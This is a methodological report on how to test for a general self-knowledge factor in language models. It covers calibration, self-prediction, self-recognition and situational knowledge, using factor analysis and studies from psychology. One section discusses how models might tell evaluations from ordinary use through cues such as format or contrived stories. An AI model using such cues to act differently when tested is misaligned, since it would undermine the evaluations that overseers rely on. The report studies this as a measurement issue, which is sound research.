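# Psychometric Tests for a General Self-Knowledge Factor in Language Models

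## What a general self-knowledge factor would be

Large language models make statements about themselves, such as what they would answer, how sure they are and whether they wrote a given paragraph. Researchers check these statements against the facts and turn the results into a self-knowledge score, which measures how accurate a model is about itself on one kind of test. Most studies look at only one kind, which leaves open whether a model that is better than another at predicting its own answers is also likely to be better calibrated, to recognise its own writing more often and to know more about its own situation.

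Psychologists developed factor analysis more than a century ago to solve the same puzzle about schoolchildren's scores in different subjects. A factor is an unobserved variable that a researcher infers from the correlations among several scores. A general self-knowledge factor would be a single factor on which all kinds of self-knowledge score load (each score rises as the factor rises) after the researcher controls for overall capability. This control is important because a model that is stronger at everything will probably do better on self-knowledge tests too. No known study has run a full factor analysis over all four kinds of score. The evidence comes from test batteries that cover some of the kinds, factor analyses of single kinds of self-report, and training experiments.

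### The four kinds

Self-prediction means forecasting one's own answer or behaviour before producing it. For example, an experimenter might ask a model, "If someone asked you to continue the series lion, otter, heron, would your next word begin with a vowel?" The experimenter then gives the model the series in a fresh conversation and checks the prediction against the model's next word. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even though the other models had been trained on records of that behaviour.

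Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers, as *Certainty robustness* (2026) also defines it. A test question might be "In what year did the Suez Canal open, and how likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that you are right?" A well-calibrated model gets about seventy right out of every hundred answers to which it gives 70% confidence. *AwarenessBench* (2026) uses a similar test with a yes-or-no judgement, in which the model answers a question and then, in a separate conversational turn, judges whether it was able to answer correctly. This tests metacognitive sensitivity more than calibration. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, whatever its average confidence. A model that gives 95% confidence to its right answers and 90% to its wrong ones separates them perfectly but is badly calibrated.

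Self-recognition is the ability to tell one's own text from text written by others. The simplest test is to ask a model, "Did you write the following paragraph?" *Know Thyself?* (2025) put that question to ten models about texts from all ten, and also asked each model to pick the author from the full list. A model that always answers no to the first question is right 90% of the time, so high accuracy can reflect a habit of answering no rather than self-recognition. Researchers disagree about whether models have this ability at all. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) contrasts two studies that found self-recognition above chance with the ten-model experiment, where models seldom managed it.

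Situational knowledge is knowing what kind of system one is and whether the current conversation is training, a test or ordinary use. A sample question is "Is a member of the public typing this, or is it an evaluation?"

These definitions don't imply that the four abilities are correlated. Good calibration might depend on some internal signal of uncertainty, self-recognition on sensitivity to style, and situational knowledge mostly on having been trained on a lot of text about language models.

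In July 2022, while at OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an early proposal for testing them as a set, which he published later. He split self-awareness into three parts and argued that each comes in degrees that suitable tests could measure. He used "self-knowledge" more narrowly than this report does, to mean knowing facts about the model with a given name, such as its architecture and who runs it. Introspection meant having some of that information directly, without inferring it from training data. Self-location meant treating facts about the named model as facts about oneself, and acting on them.

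Kokotajlo described a test for introspection with two imaginary models of similar size and training, BigBot and OmegaStar. Each forecasts whether its own answers and the other model's answers will be correct. Suppose BigBot's forecasts are 95% accurate about itself and 90% accurate about OmegaStar, while OmegaStar's are 90% accurate about both models. Kokotajlo took this pattern as a sign of introspection, because shared training data can't easily explain BigBot's higher accuracy about itself.

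He also sketched three imaginary systems, each with two of the parts and almost none of the third. OracleBot, for instance, has a detailed and accurate picture of a model named OracleBot and some direct access to its workings, but never connects any of this to what it does. Such cases make it plausible that the parts are separable in principle. They don't rule out a general factor, because a factor depends on how the abilities vary among the models that developers actually build. Arm length and leg length correlate across people, even though one can imagine a person with very long arms and very short legs.

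### From a table of scores to a factor

The analysis starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per self-knowledge score, for example thirty models and four scores. Rescaling each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 makes scores in different units comparable. The next step is to compute the correlation between each pair of columns, which ranges from −1 to 1. A positive correlation means that models above average on one score tend to be above average on the other. Four scores make six pairs, and their correlations fill a four-by-four matrix with 1s on the diagonal.

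Eigenvalues summarise that matrix. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from model to model, given that the squared weights must add up to 1. Its variance is the first eigenvalue. Each later component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all earlier components, and its variance is the next eigenvalue. The four eigenvalues always add up to 4 because each score has a variance of 1. If the scores are uncorrelated with one another, every eigenvalue is 1.

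Now suppose every correlation is 0.5. The best weights are equal, and the eigenvalues are 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The first component accounts for 2.5 of the 4 units of variance, or 62.5%.

A principal component is only a sum of the scores, with the noise in each score included. A common factor is a hypothesis about where the scores come from. It treats score i as

x_i = λ_i f + e_i

where f is the factor, λ_i is the loading of score i, and e_i is whatever is peculiar to that test, whether noise or a special skill. If the e terms don't correlate with one another or with f, the correlation between scores i and j has to equal λ_i × λ_j. With every correlation at 0.5 and equal loadings, each loading is the square root of 0.5, about 0.71, and the factor accounts for 50% of the variance. The component's larger share of 62.5% comes from the piece of each e term that it takes in along the way. In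 practice the two methods often give similar results, as *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* notes.

A factor that causes test scores is still conceptually very different from one that only summarizes them. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate the difference with thermometers and economic indices. Readings from many mediocre thermometers in many places yield one factor, temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also combines many numbers into one, but no one thinks the index causes them.

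For a second example, suppose self-prediction and calibration correlate at 0.6, as do self-recognition and situational knowledge, and every correlation across the two pairs is 0.1. The eigenvalues are 1.8, 1.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Two are well above 1, which suggests two factors, each with loadings of about 0.77 on its own pair. Yet the first component still correlates at 0.67 with all four scores and accounts for 45% of the variance, so a researcher who looked only at that component would mistakenly report a general factor.

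We can detect this mistake by comparing r₁₂ × r₃₄ with r₁₃ × r₂₄. If one factor produces all the correlations, the two products must be equal, since both come to λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. Both are 0.25 in the first example, but they are 0.36 and 0.01 in the second. Charles Spearman, the psychologist who proposed a general factor of human intelligence in 1904, relied on tetrads, the differences between such products (Tredoux, 2025, *A Gaggle of g's*).

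The statistician Cosma Shalizi's essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) shows that a large first factor is weak evidence of a common cause. When all the correlations among a set of scores are positive, every score must load positively on the first factor. Shalizi generated a thousand random sets of positive correlations among five variables, with no underlying cause, and a single factor described 47% of the variance on average.

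Factor analysis can be exploratory or confirmatory. In exploratory analysis, the researcher fixes no structure beforehand. Software finds the loadings, and the researcher chooses the number of factors, often by comparing the eigenvalues with those from random data of the same size. In confirmatory analysis, the researcher specifies in advance which scores load on which factors, then tests whether those factors account for all the correlations between scores. Shalizi gives the example of a data set of ten car attributes. Two factors, roughly size and sportiness, describe 83% of the variance, but the two-factor model fails the confirmatory test because horsepower and gas mileage still correlate after accounting for both factors. A serious claim for a general self-knowledge factor would need to pass this stricter kind of test, with a capability factor also in the model.

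### Four possible results

If two self-knowledge scores correlate at r with each other, and each correlates at c with overall capability, their correlation after controlling for capability is (r − c²) / (1 − c²). The table applies this formula to invented numbers.

| Result | Correlations among the four scores | Each score's correlation with capability | Correlations left after removing capability | First two eigenvalues, before → after |
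|---|---|---|---|---|
| One self-knowledge factor | all 0.5 | 0.5 | all 0.33 | 2.5, 0.5 → 2.0, 0.67 |
| Several factors | 0.6 within pairs, 0.1 between | 0.3 | 0.56 within pairs, 0.01 between | 1.8, 1.4 → 1.58, 1.54 |
| No structure | all 0 | 0 | all 0 | 1, 1 → 1, 1 |
| One factor that is only capability | all 0.5 | 0.71 | all 0 | 2.5, 0.5 → 1, 1 |

The top and bottom rows start from the same matrix of correlations among the four self-knowledge scores, so no analysis of those scores alone can distinguish a general self-knowledge factor from general capability. Distinguishing them requires a separate measure of capability on the same models.

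Real correlation matrices are less tidy. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models from the GPT-3 generation on 27 ordinary tasks. The average correlation was 0.56, higher than in the one-factor row of the table, but three factors fit the data best. They interpreted these as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, and even the three-factor model fit poorly, as one would expect with so few models. It may be just as hard to tell whether self-knowledge has one factor or several.

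### Three causes, one matrix

Even if all six correlations were positive after controlling for capability and a confirmatory test supported a single factor, we still wouldn't know what produced this result. Researchers who study human intelligence have at least three explanations for why test scores correlate, and each can produce the matrix in which every correlation is 0.5.

Spearman explained the correlations between school grades by a common cause. In his account, a pupil's grade in English is the sum of a general factor, a factor specific to English, and noise, and only the general factor makes grades in different subjects correlate. If two subjects each have a loading of 0.71 on the general factor, their grades correlate at 0.5. Spearman thought of the general factor as a kind of mental energy. For language models, the counterpart would be one mechanism that reads the model's own state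 and is used in all four tests.

Test scores can appear to share a general factor without having a common cause, as the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916). He and his students simulated ten tests on a class of 36 boys by throwing 145 dice for each boy. Of these dice, 109 each counted towards only one test and the other 36 counted towards several. No die counted towards more than five tests, so there was no general factor. The correlations between the tests still passed Spearman's criterion for one, and Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand subjects even to begin to tell his arrangement from a real general factor.

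In his later version, each test draws at random on a large pool of small independent elements, called bonds. If one test uses a fraction p of the pool and another uses a fraction q, their expected correlation is √(pq). If every test uses half the pool, the expected correlation between any two tests is 0.5. Self-knowledge tests could easily overlap in this way, for example by drawing on the same skill at following an answer format or the same general knowledge about AI systems.

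Van der Maas's account is mutualism. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), start from lakes. If lakes with clean water also have more fish and more plant species, an ecologist doesn't look for a hidden quantity of lake energy, because the parts of an ecosystem support one another. Their model treats mental abilities likewise:

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ_j M_ij x_j x_i / K_i

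In the mutualism model, ability x_i grows at rate a_i towards its own limit K_i, and every other ability x_j adds to its growth with strength M_ij. When growth stops, x_i equals K_i plus the sum of M_ij x_j. The final abilities correlate even if their limits are independent. For example, with four abilities whose limits are independent and have equal variance, setting every M_ij to about 0.16 makes every correlation 0.5. Van der Maas and colleagues state that, in general, mutualism with equal interactions implies exactly the same covariance matrix as a one-factor model with equal loadings. In a language model, mutualism would mean that progress on one kind of self-knowledge during training makes the others easier to learn.

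Researchers have not agreed in a century on what the general factor is, and each account has its critics. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected to sampling on the grounds that some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, and that brain damage can impair one ability and spare the rest. Tredoux makes the more basic objection that a bond that can contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson had only cut Spearman's factor into small parts and renamed them. That seems a fair criticism of the later theory of bonds, but less so of the 1916 dice model, in which no die contributed to more than half the tests. Critics of mutualism objected that the general factor is already stable at age three, when abilities have had little time to reinforce one another, but its defenders dispute the premise.

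Correlations measured at a single time can't distinguish the three accounts, but repeated measurements can help. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25 and measured 566 of them again about a year and a half later. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this pattern, but the general-factor account does not.

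### Differences between models, processes inside a model

A factor would also be limited in what it could reveal about any single model, because it would describe differences between models. In 2003 the psychometricians Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden illustrated the same limit for general intelligence with the example of Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the item, holds it in working memory, tries a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. General intelligence is a variable that explains why Einstein scores higher than someone else. It is not one of the steps he takes, and replicating the factor many times would not make it part of his reasoning.

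The point applies to language models in much the same way. A factor found across thirty models would describe how those models differ from one another. Two models could have the same score on it for different reasons, one because it has a real signal of its own uncertainty and the other because its training rewarded cautious phrasing. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations in which each individual had a different factor structure, yet a one- or two-factor model still fitted the population very well.

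The philosopher Naftali Weinberger does not accept so sharp a line. He argued that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within the subject. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom credits Weinberger with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind such models are.

In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 young adults work on nine cognitive tasks on about a hundred days each, then computed the correlations between tasks separately for each person across days. The resulting structures varied from person to person and differed greatly from the one found between people, and the general factor was much weaker within persons. This kind of study is easier to run on language models. An experimenter can test one model hundreds of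 times, under varied prompts or at successive stages of training, and see whether its self-prediction improves on the same occasions as its calibration. A table with one row per model can't show this, however many models it includes, because it doesn't record how each model's scores vary across occasions.

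## Turning four kinds of self-knowledge into scores

For each set of questions, an experimenter has to reduce a model's answers to one score. Every known scoring method also measures something besides self-knowledge. That matters in the search for a general factor, because two scores that rise for the same irrelevant reason will correlate.

### Confidence in words

In a calibration test, the experimenter marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. To get the expected calibration error (ECE), the experimenter sorts the N answers into bins of similar confidence, then compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin b, which holds n_b answers:

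ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared gap between the confidence c_i in answer i and the mark y_i:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

The best possible value of both is zero, but neither isolates metacognitive sensitivity. Researchers often measure that with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 if every right answer got more confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if confidence carries no information about correctness.

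Suppose two models take the same ten-question test and each gets seven right. Model A gives 70% confidence to all ten answers. Model B gives 95% to its seven right answers and 90% to its three wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.305 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.245 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A has no calibration error and no metacognitive sensitivity. Matching its confidence to its average accuracy on tests like this one is enough to eliminate calibration error, but that confidence doesn't show which three answers are wrong. Model B's confidence separates every wrong answer from the right ones, yet its ECE and Brier score are worse. The ECE also depends on how the experimenter chooses the bins. If confidence levels of 90% and 95% shared a bin, Model B's ECE would be 0.235.

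Being better at answering the questions can also improve these numbers. If Model A got nine answers right and gave 90% confidence every time, its Brier score would fall from 0.21 to 0.09, although its confidence would still be useless for finding the mistake. Skill can also raise the AUROC, though less obviously. Suppose a model judges whether statements are true or false from noisy evidence, and its confidence depends only on how strong that evidence is. Under the standard assumption of normally distributed noise, its AUROC is about 0.66 if it gets 69% of the statements right and about 0.80 if it gets 84% right, even though its self-knowledge is the same in both cases.

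The psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a remedy in 2012. It starts from d′, which measures how well someone tells two kinds of item apart:

d′ = z(share of true statements called true) − z(share of false statements called true)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. With shares of 84% and 16%, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. The experimenter then measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce that separation if confidence reflected all the evidence behind the answers. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.7, so the confidence ratings did not reflect all of that evidence. The imaginary model above has a ratio of 1 at both levels of skill. A ratio above 1 is possible, for example if a model notices a slip after answering.

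Even a ratio of 1 doesn't show that a model monitors itself through a separate process. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that confidence can track accuracy simply because both depend on the same evidence about the question.

Current models can also be poorly calibrated but still sensitive to whether their answers are right. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name a text's author and state their confidence. On recent public texts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 17% confident on average but right 27% of the time, so it was underconfident. Yet in the quarter of cases where it gave at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time, which implies about 7% accuracy in the rest.

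Some of this sensitivity may come from a cue that any model could use. Well-known authors are easier to identify, and a model can detect that a text sounds like someone famous without using any information about itself. An experimenter can check for such cues by asking how likely AI systems in general are to get the item right.

### Confidence in choices

Models can produce a plausible statement of confidence from the human writing in their training data alone. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore examined how models use their confidence rather than what they say about it. The idea comes from animal research in which the animal can decline a trial when it is unsure.

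Before playing Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model takes a baseline test. It then sees fifty other questions from the same dataset and whether an imaginary teammate got each one right. In the main phase, it goes through a set of questions from the baseline test and either answers each one or passes it to the teammate. The aim is to maximise the team's number of right answers, so the model should keep the questions it is likely to get right.

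One way to score these choices is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which an interim report on the games, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, used. Suppose a model keeps a questions that it got right at baseline and b that it got wrong, and delegates c that it got right and d that it got wrong. Then

MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The highest value in the interim report was 0.32. A model with 100 right and 100 wrong answers at baseline would get that score by keeping 66 of the right answers and 34 of the wrong ones.

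But a model could also decide whether to answer based on how hard a question looks. Ackerman's main score is therefore a partial correlation between baseline correctness and the decision to answer, controlling for the question's subject, length and other visible signs of difficulty. Where possible, the controls include the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

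Ackerman tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 on science reasoning and factual recall, each with multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Many of the partial correlations were significantly above zero, but none exceeded 0.3. Few models succeeded on all four question sets, though newer models generally did better.

The values are low partly because the models' uncertainty was a weak guide to whether their answers were right. Where output token probabilities were available, they separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. Ackerman therefore also correlated the decisions with the entropy of the baseline answer, which is high when a model spreads its probability over several options. The best model reached nearly 0.5 on this score. The score is probably a fairer measure of whether a model uses its uncertainty, because it doesn't require that uncertainty to predict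 correctness.

Visible signs of difficulty often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did. These signs misled several models, which delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers although they had done better than average on those. Delegation also depended on a model's level of confidence. Some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models almost always leaned towards answering. A model that keeps nearly every question can't get a high score, whatever it knows about itself. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with the teammate than the stronger of the two would have done alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones.

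Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model knows what it would answer. The model sees a baseline question again, with its earlier answer blanked out. The prompt states that the answer was wrong, which may or may not be true, and tells the model to choose a different one. To avoid repeating itself, the model has to work out what it said before. Because any change of wording makes models change some answers, Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the prompt states only that the response got lost. The score is

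lift = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game scores 0.3/0.8, or 0.375.

A model could also raise its change rate by guessing at random, choosing an implausible option or adding noise to its choice. Ackerman looked for signs of each. Random guessing should give only chance accuracy on the questions the model first got wrong. A model that avoids its first choice should favour the option it ranked second at baseline, but one that picks implausible options shouldn't. Added noise should raise the entropy of the answers. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had an elevated change rate that none of these strategies could explain on both multiple-choice question sets.

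Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. They also changed more often when they had been less sure at baseline, even though an uncertain answer should be harder to foresee and avoid. In a conference summary of the same work, Ackerman (2026) adds that the games can't fully rule out the possibility that training taught the models some facts about their own abilities.

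### Predicting one's own answer

Predictions are implicit in the Second Chance Game, but in *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) had models state their predictions. They gave a model a hypothetical prompt, such as a series of countries to continue, and asked for a property of its response, such as the second letter. They didn't ask for the whole response because a model could produce that by ignoring the hypothetical framing and answering the prompt. The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

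The chance level for such a test depends on how varied the model's behaviour is. If a model continues number series with an even number 80% of the time, it can get 80% accuracy by always predicting "even". Binder and colleagues therefore used the most common answer as their baseline. Before special training, the models scored about the same as this baseline or lower.

The central experiment compared two forecasters of the same model. The researchers fine-tuned a model, M1, on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then fine-tuned a second model, M2, on the same number and mix of examples of M1's behaviour. Both had to predict M1 on six datasets that they had not seen in training. The score is

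self-prediction advantage = M1's accuracy about M1 − M2's accuracy about M1

Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it with 31.8%, an advantage of 16.7 percentage points for Llama. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted it with 36.6%. Since each model predicted itself better than the other did, a difference in general skill can't explain both results. A lack of data doesn't explain GPT-4o's lower accuracy on Llama either, because that accuracy levelled off at about 35% when GPT-4o learned from more examples of Llama's behaviour. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points.

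In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without telling it how its behaviour had changed. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the model was not just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

It is less clear what the model was doing instead. Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model must have privileged access, meaning that its report depends on internal states and can't be worked out from the input alone. It must also represent something about its own processing, not merely carry it out. They object that a model could predict itself by self-simulation, which meets only the first condition. It would compute its answer to the hypothetical prompt, then read off the second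 letter. A person can likewise find out whether they would give an odd answer to 17 × 23 by working out the product, without learning anything about their own mind. Binder and colleagues had themselves suggested self-simulation as the likely mechanism.

If they are right, the score is still a valid measure of how accurately a model predicts itself, and another model still lacks the same access. But the score would rise with the ability to perform two steps silently, which is an ordinary capability. The failures in the experiment fit this account. Models had trouble predicting the third word of their output or the name of the main character in a story they would write, both of which require a longer simulation. Self-simulation also weakens one reason to expect a general factor. A model that predicts its answer by silently producing it doesn't need a mechanism that monitors its uncertainty,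 so self-prediction and calibration might have little in common.

The advantage also depends on the choice of M2, because a weak or badly trained M2 makes M1 look more self-aware. Song and colleagues, as summarised by Singh and colleagues, argue for a stricter comparison, in which a model must be more reliable about itself than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of compute.

Some tests don't even require privileged access. In an experiment that Singh and colleagues re-examined, researchers labeled texts based on the models' own internal activity. The models were shown labeled examples and had to predict the labels for new texts. A simple classifier given only the input did at least as well, so the models could have succeeded just by reading the text.

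### Recognising one's own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) used the two standard designs for testing self-recognition. In the pairwise design, a model sees its own summary of a news article next to one by a person or another model, and chooses the one it wrote. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%, so the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the model's confidence in the right choice. GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate, against a chance level of 50%.

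In the single-text design, the model reads one summary and answers yes or no to whether it wrote it. GPT-4 very rarely answered yes, even for its own text, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to answer yes. To make the results comparable with the pairwise ones, the researchers divided the probability of "yes" for the model's own text by the sum of the "yes" probabilities for its own text and the other text. If GPT-4 gives "yes" a 4% probability for its own summary and 2% for someone else's, it scores 0.67, even though it answers no to both.

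St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, corrected for such habits in another way:

score = ½ × (share of own texts claimed + share of others' texts disclaimed)

A model gets 0.5 if it always answers no, always answers yes, or guesses at random. The correction matters most when few of the texts are the model's own. In *Know Thyself?*, always answering no would have been right 90% of the time, while the ten models averaged 82% on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500 words. When they had to pick the author from a list of ten, they were right 10 to 11% of the time, which is what guessing would give.

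A preference for better writing is harder to correct for, and it can easily be mistaken for self-recognition. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) had ten models write questions that might reveal who was answering, like a bank's security questions. Each model later had to pick its own answer from two, three or five. Claude 3 Opus appeared to recognise its own answers, choosing them over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. A model that recognised nothing and had no preference would be right half the time, so GPT-3.5 must have had some reason to favour Opus's answers. When the researchers asked which answer was better, the pattern of choices was much the same.

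If each model always picked the better text as its own, its score would be the share of comparison texts that seemed worse than its own. The same model might score 90% against texts from weak models and 20% against texts from strong ones. These scores would rank the models by how well they write, and would probably correlate strongly with overall capability.

St. Amand and colleagues measured the size of this effect in up to 21 models. They used Elo scores, which summarise human votes on which of two models gave the better response. The Elo gap between a model and the author of the other text explained 23 to 34% of the variation in that model's accuracy, depending on the format. In the pairwise design, how often a model chose its own text as better explained 61 to 89% of the variation in recognition, depending on the type of text.

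Quality does not seem to explain the results fully. In the ordinary pairwise format, 21 of 23 model set-ups had an estimated accuracy above 50% against a rival of equal Elo, and the margin was statistically clear for 17 of them. The researchers did not control for length or correctness, though, so some of the remaining accuracy above chance may come from those cues. When the text instead appeared as the model's own earlier turn in the conversation, and the model judged it without a rival text to compare, estimated accuracy at equal Elo was always within five points of chance.

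Quality causes the same problem when researchers measure whether a model favours its own text. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) notes that a model may rate its own answers higher just because they are better, so it compares the model's ratings with separate judgements of quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the preference was no longer significant after controlling for quality and how harshly each model graded.

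The choice of comparison texts also determines what a high score means. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B claimed its own one-sentence summaries with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 and human summaries with a probability near zero. It claimed summaries by its base model, the version before assistant training, with about the same probability as its own. If the test used only human texts for comparison, the model would get a nearly perfect score just by telling AI writing from human writing. When Llama wrote in the style of a pirate, it later claimed the text with a probability of only 0.05.

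Models may have a real signal for recognizing their own text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that each of five models was more certain what would come next (had lower entropy) when reading its own text than when reading any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion, so even a genuine cue to authorship may be stronger in more capable models.

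By November 2026, the best models had become very good at the related task of identifying which company's model wrote a text. Desai and colleagues gave models texts by 34 language models and asked who wrote each one, without listing candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did just as well, which suggests that the skill relies on knowledge of each company's style and requires no special access to oneself. But Fable 5.2 named the exact version correctly for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The best models also attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude.

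A self-recognition score depends on whether "self" means any model from the same company or only the exact same version. The first definition could put the best models close to 100%, and the second could put nearly every model close to zero. In either case, scores would vary too little to correlate with anything.

### Knowing one's situation

Most tests of situational knowledge are quizzes, scored by the share of right answers. Some items concern identity, such as "Which company trained you?" In others, the model must judge whether a passage comes from training or from a conversation with a user, or whether a conversation is a test or ordinary use. With k equally likely options, random guessing gives an expected score of 1/k.

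Scores on identity items depend heavily on what developers have taught the model. *Know Thyself?* tested whether models could say what each of ten model names referred to. Most could place the major families, such as Claude and Gemini, but few recognised GLM. In another task, GPT-5 ruled out its own name from a list of candidates on the grounds that OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. Most text about a model appears after its release, so a model may get such an item wrong unless its developer supplies the answer late in training or in the prompt.

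Binder and colleagues give "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" as an example of a true statement about oneself that probably requires no introspection. One model might repeat the name from its training data, while another might infer it from its writing style and knowledge cutoff. Both get one mark, although only the second inferred anything about itself.

Even when nobody taught a model a fact about itself directly, it can be hard to tell whether the model reports that fact by inspecting itself or by looking up a stored description. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o on choices between products such as condos and refrigerators. The right choices depended on random weights assigned to the products' attributes, but the training data never mentioned the weights. When the researchers asked the model how much each attribute mattered to it, its reports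 correlated at 0.54 with the weights that drove its choices. The model might have inspected its own decision process, or it might have looked up a description of its preferences stored during training, and its score would be the same either way.

The prompt can also reveal the answer. In an early run by Desai and colleagues, Claude had access to a user's email address through a coding tool and quoted it when naming that user as the author of a text. The researchers ran most of their later tests without such tools. A test of situational knowledge needs the same care, because a system prompt often states the model's name and purpose.

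If an experimenter asks a model whether the current conversation is a test, the right answer is always yes. Test-or-use items therefore need recorded conversations from both evaluations and ordinary use, with the same correction as in self-recognition, so that a model that always answers "test" gets 0.5. Any careful reader might still recognize an evaluation by its multiple-choice format or contrived story, and stage-of-training items can contain similar clues. Comparing the model's score with another model's accuracy on the same transcripts would help show how much of the score comes from such cues, much like the comparison with M2 in the self-prediction experiment.

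The table lists what a model can score on each kind of test without self-knowledge, and what else can raise the score.

| Kind | Typical score | Chance level | Main contaminants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, including metacognitive sensitivity | ECE or Brier score; AUROC or meta-d′/d′ | No fixed level for ECE or Brier (constant confidence can give an ECE of 0); 0.5 for AUROC; 0 for meta-d′/d′ | Skill at the questions (Brier, AUROC); confidence level (ECE, Brier); visible signs of difficulty |
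| Self-prediction | Accuracy, or advantage over another model | Share of the most common answer for accuracy; 0 for the advantage | Predictable behaviour; skill at silent two-step reasoning; a weak rival |
| Self-recognition | Accuracy on pairs, or average accuracy on own and others' texts | 0.5; 1/n when choosing from n authors | Preference for better text; order of the texts; knowledge of a company's style |
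| Situational knowledge | Share of items right | 1/k with k options; 0.5 for balanced test-or-use items | Facts from training or the prompt; clues that any reader could use |

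## How reliable the scores and how numerous the models must be

Psychologists have long studied whether people who judge their own answers well in one subject also do so in others. These studies cover only confidence in one's answers, so even a clear result would not establish a general factor across all four kinds of self-knowledge. But they show how many participants and questions this sort of research needs.

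### Confidence across subjects in people

Pallier, Wilkinson and colleagues (2002), in *The Role of Individual Differences in the Accuracy of Confidence Judgments*, tested 520 US Air Force recruits on vocabulary, general knowledge, visual puzzles and abstract reasoning, with a multiple-choice and an open-ended test of each. The recruits rated their confidence after every question. Average confidence on each test correlated with average confidence on every other test, with coefficients from 0.21 to 0.72. In a confirmatory factor analysis that also included five ability factors, all eight confidence scores loaded on a single factor, with loadings from 0.38 to 0.74. The researchers revised their first model several times to reach this fit, so it is weaker evidence than a model fixed in advance would be. But a second experiment, with 107 students and added tests of hearing and smell, also produced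 a confidence factor, which covered every task except telling pitches apart.

A person can be highly confident without having self-knowledge. Pallier and colleagues also computed each recruit's bias, which is average confidence minus the share of right answers. They compared results across the multiple-choice and open-ended tests to avoid correlating two numbers that came from the same answers. Confidence on one format correlated at 0.35 and 0.55 with bias on the other, while accuracy correlated with bias on the other format at only −0.13 and −0.23. So a recruit's bias depended more on a general habit of being sure or unsure than on ability. A language model that habitually gives 95% confidence would likewise make similar calibration errors in many subjects, and a researcher could mistake that consistency for a general ability.

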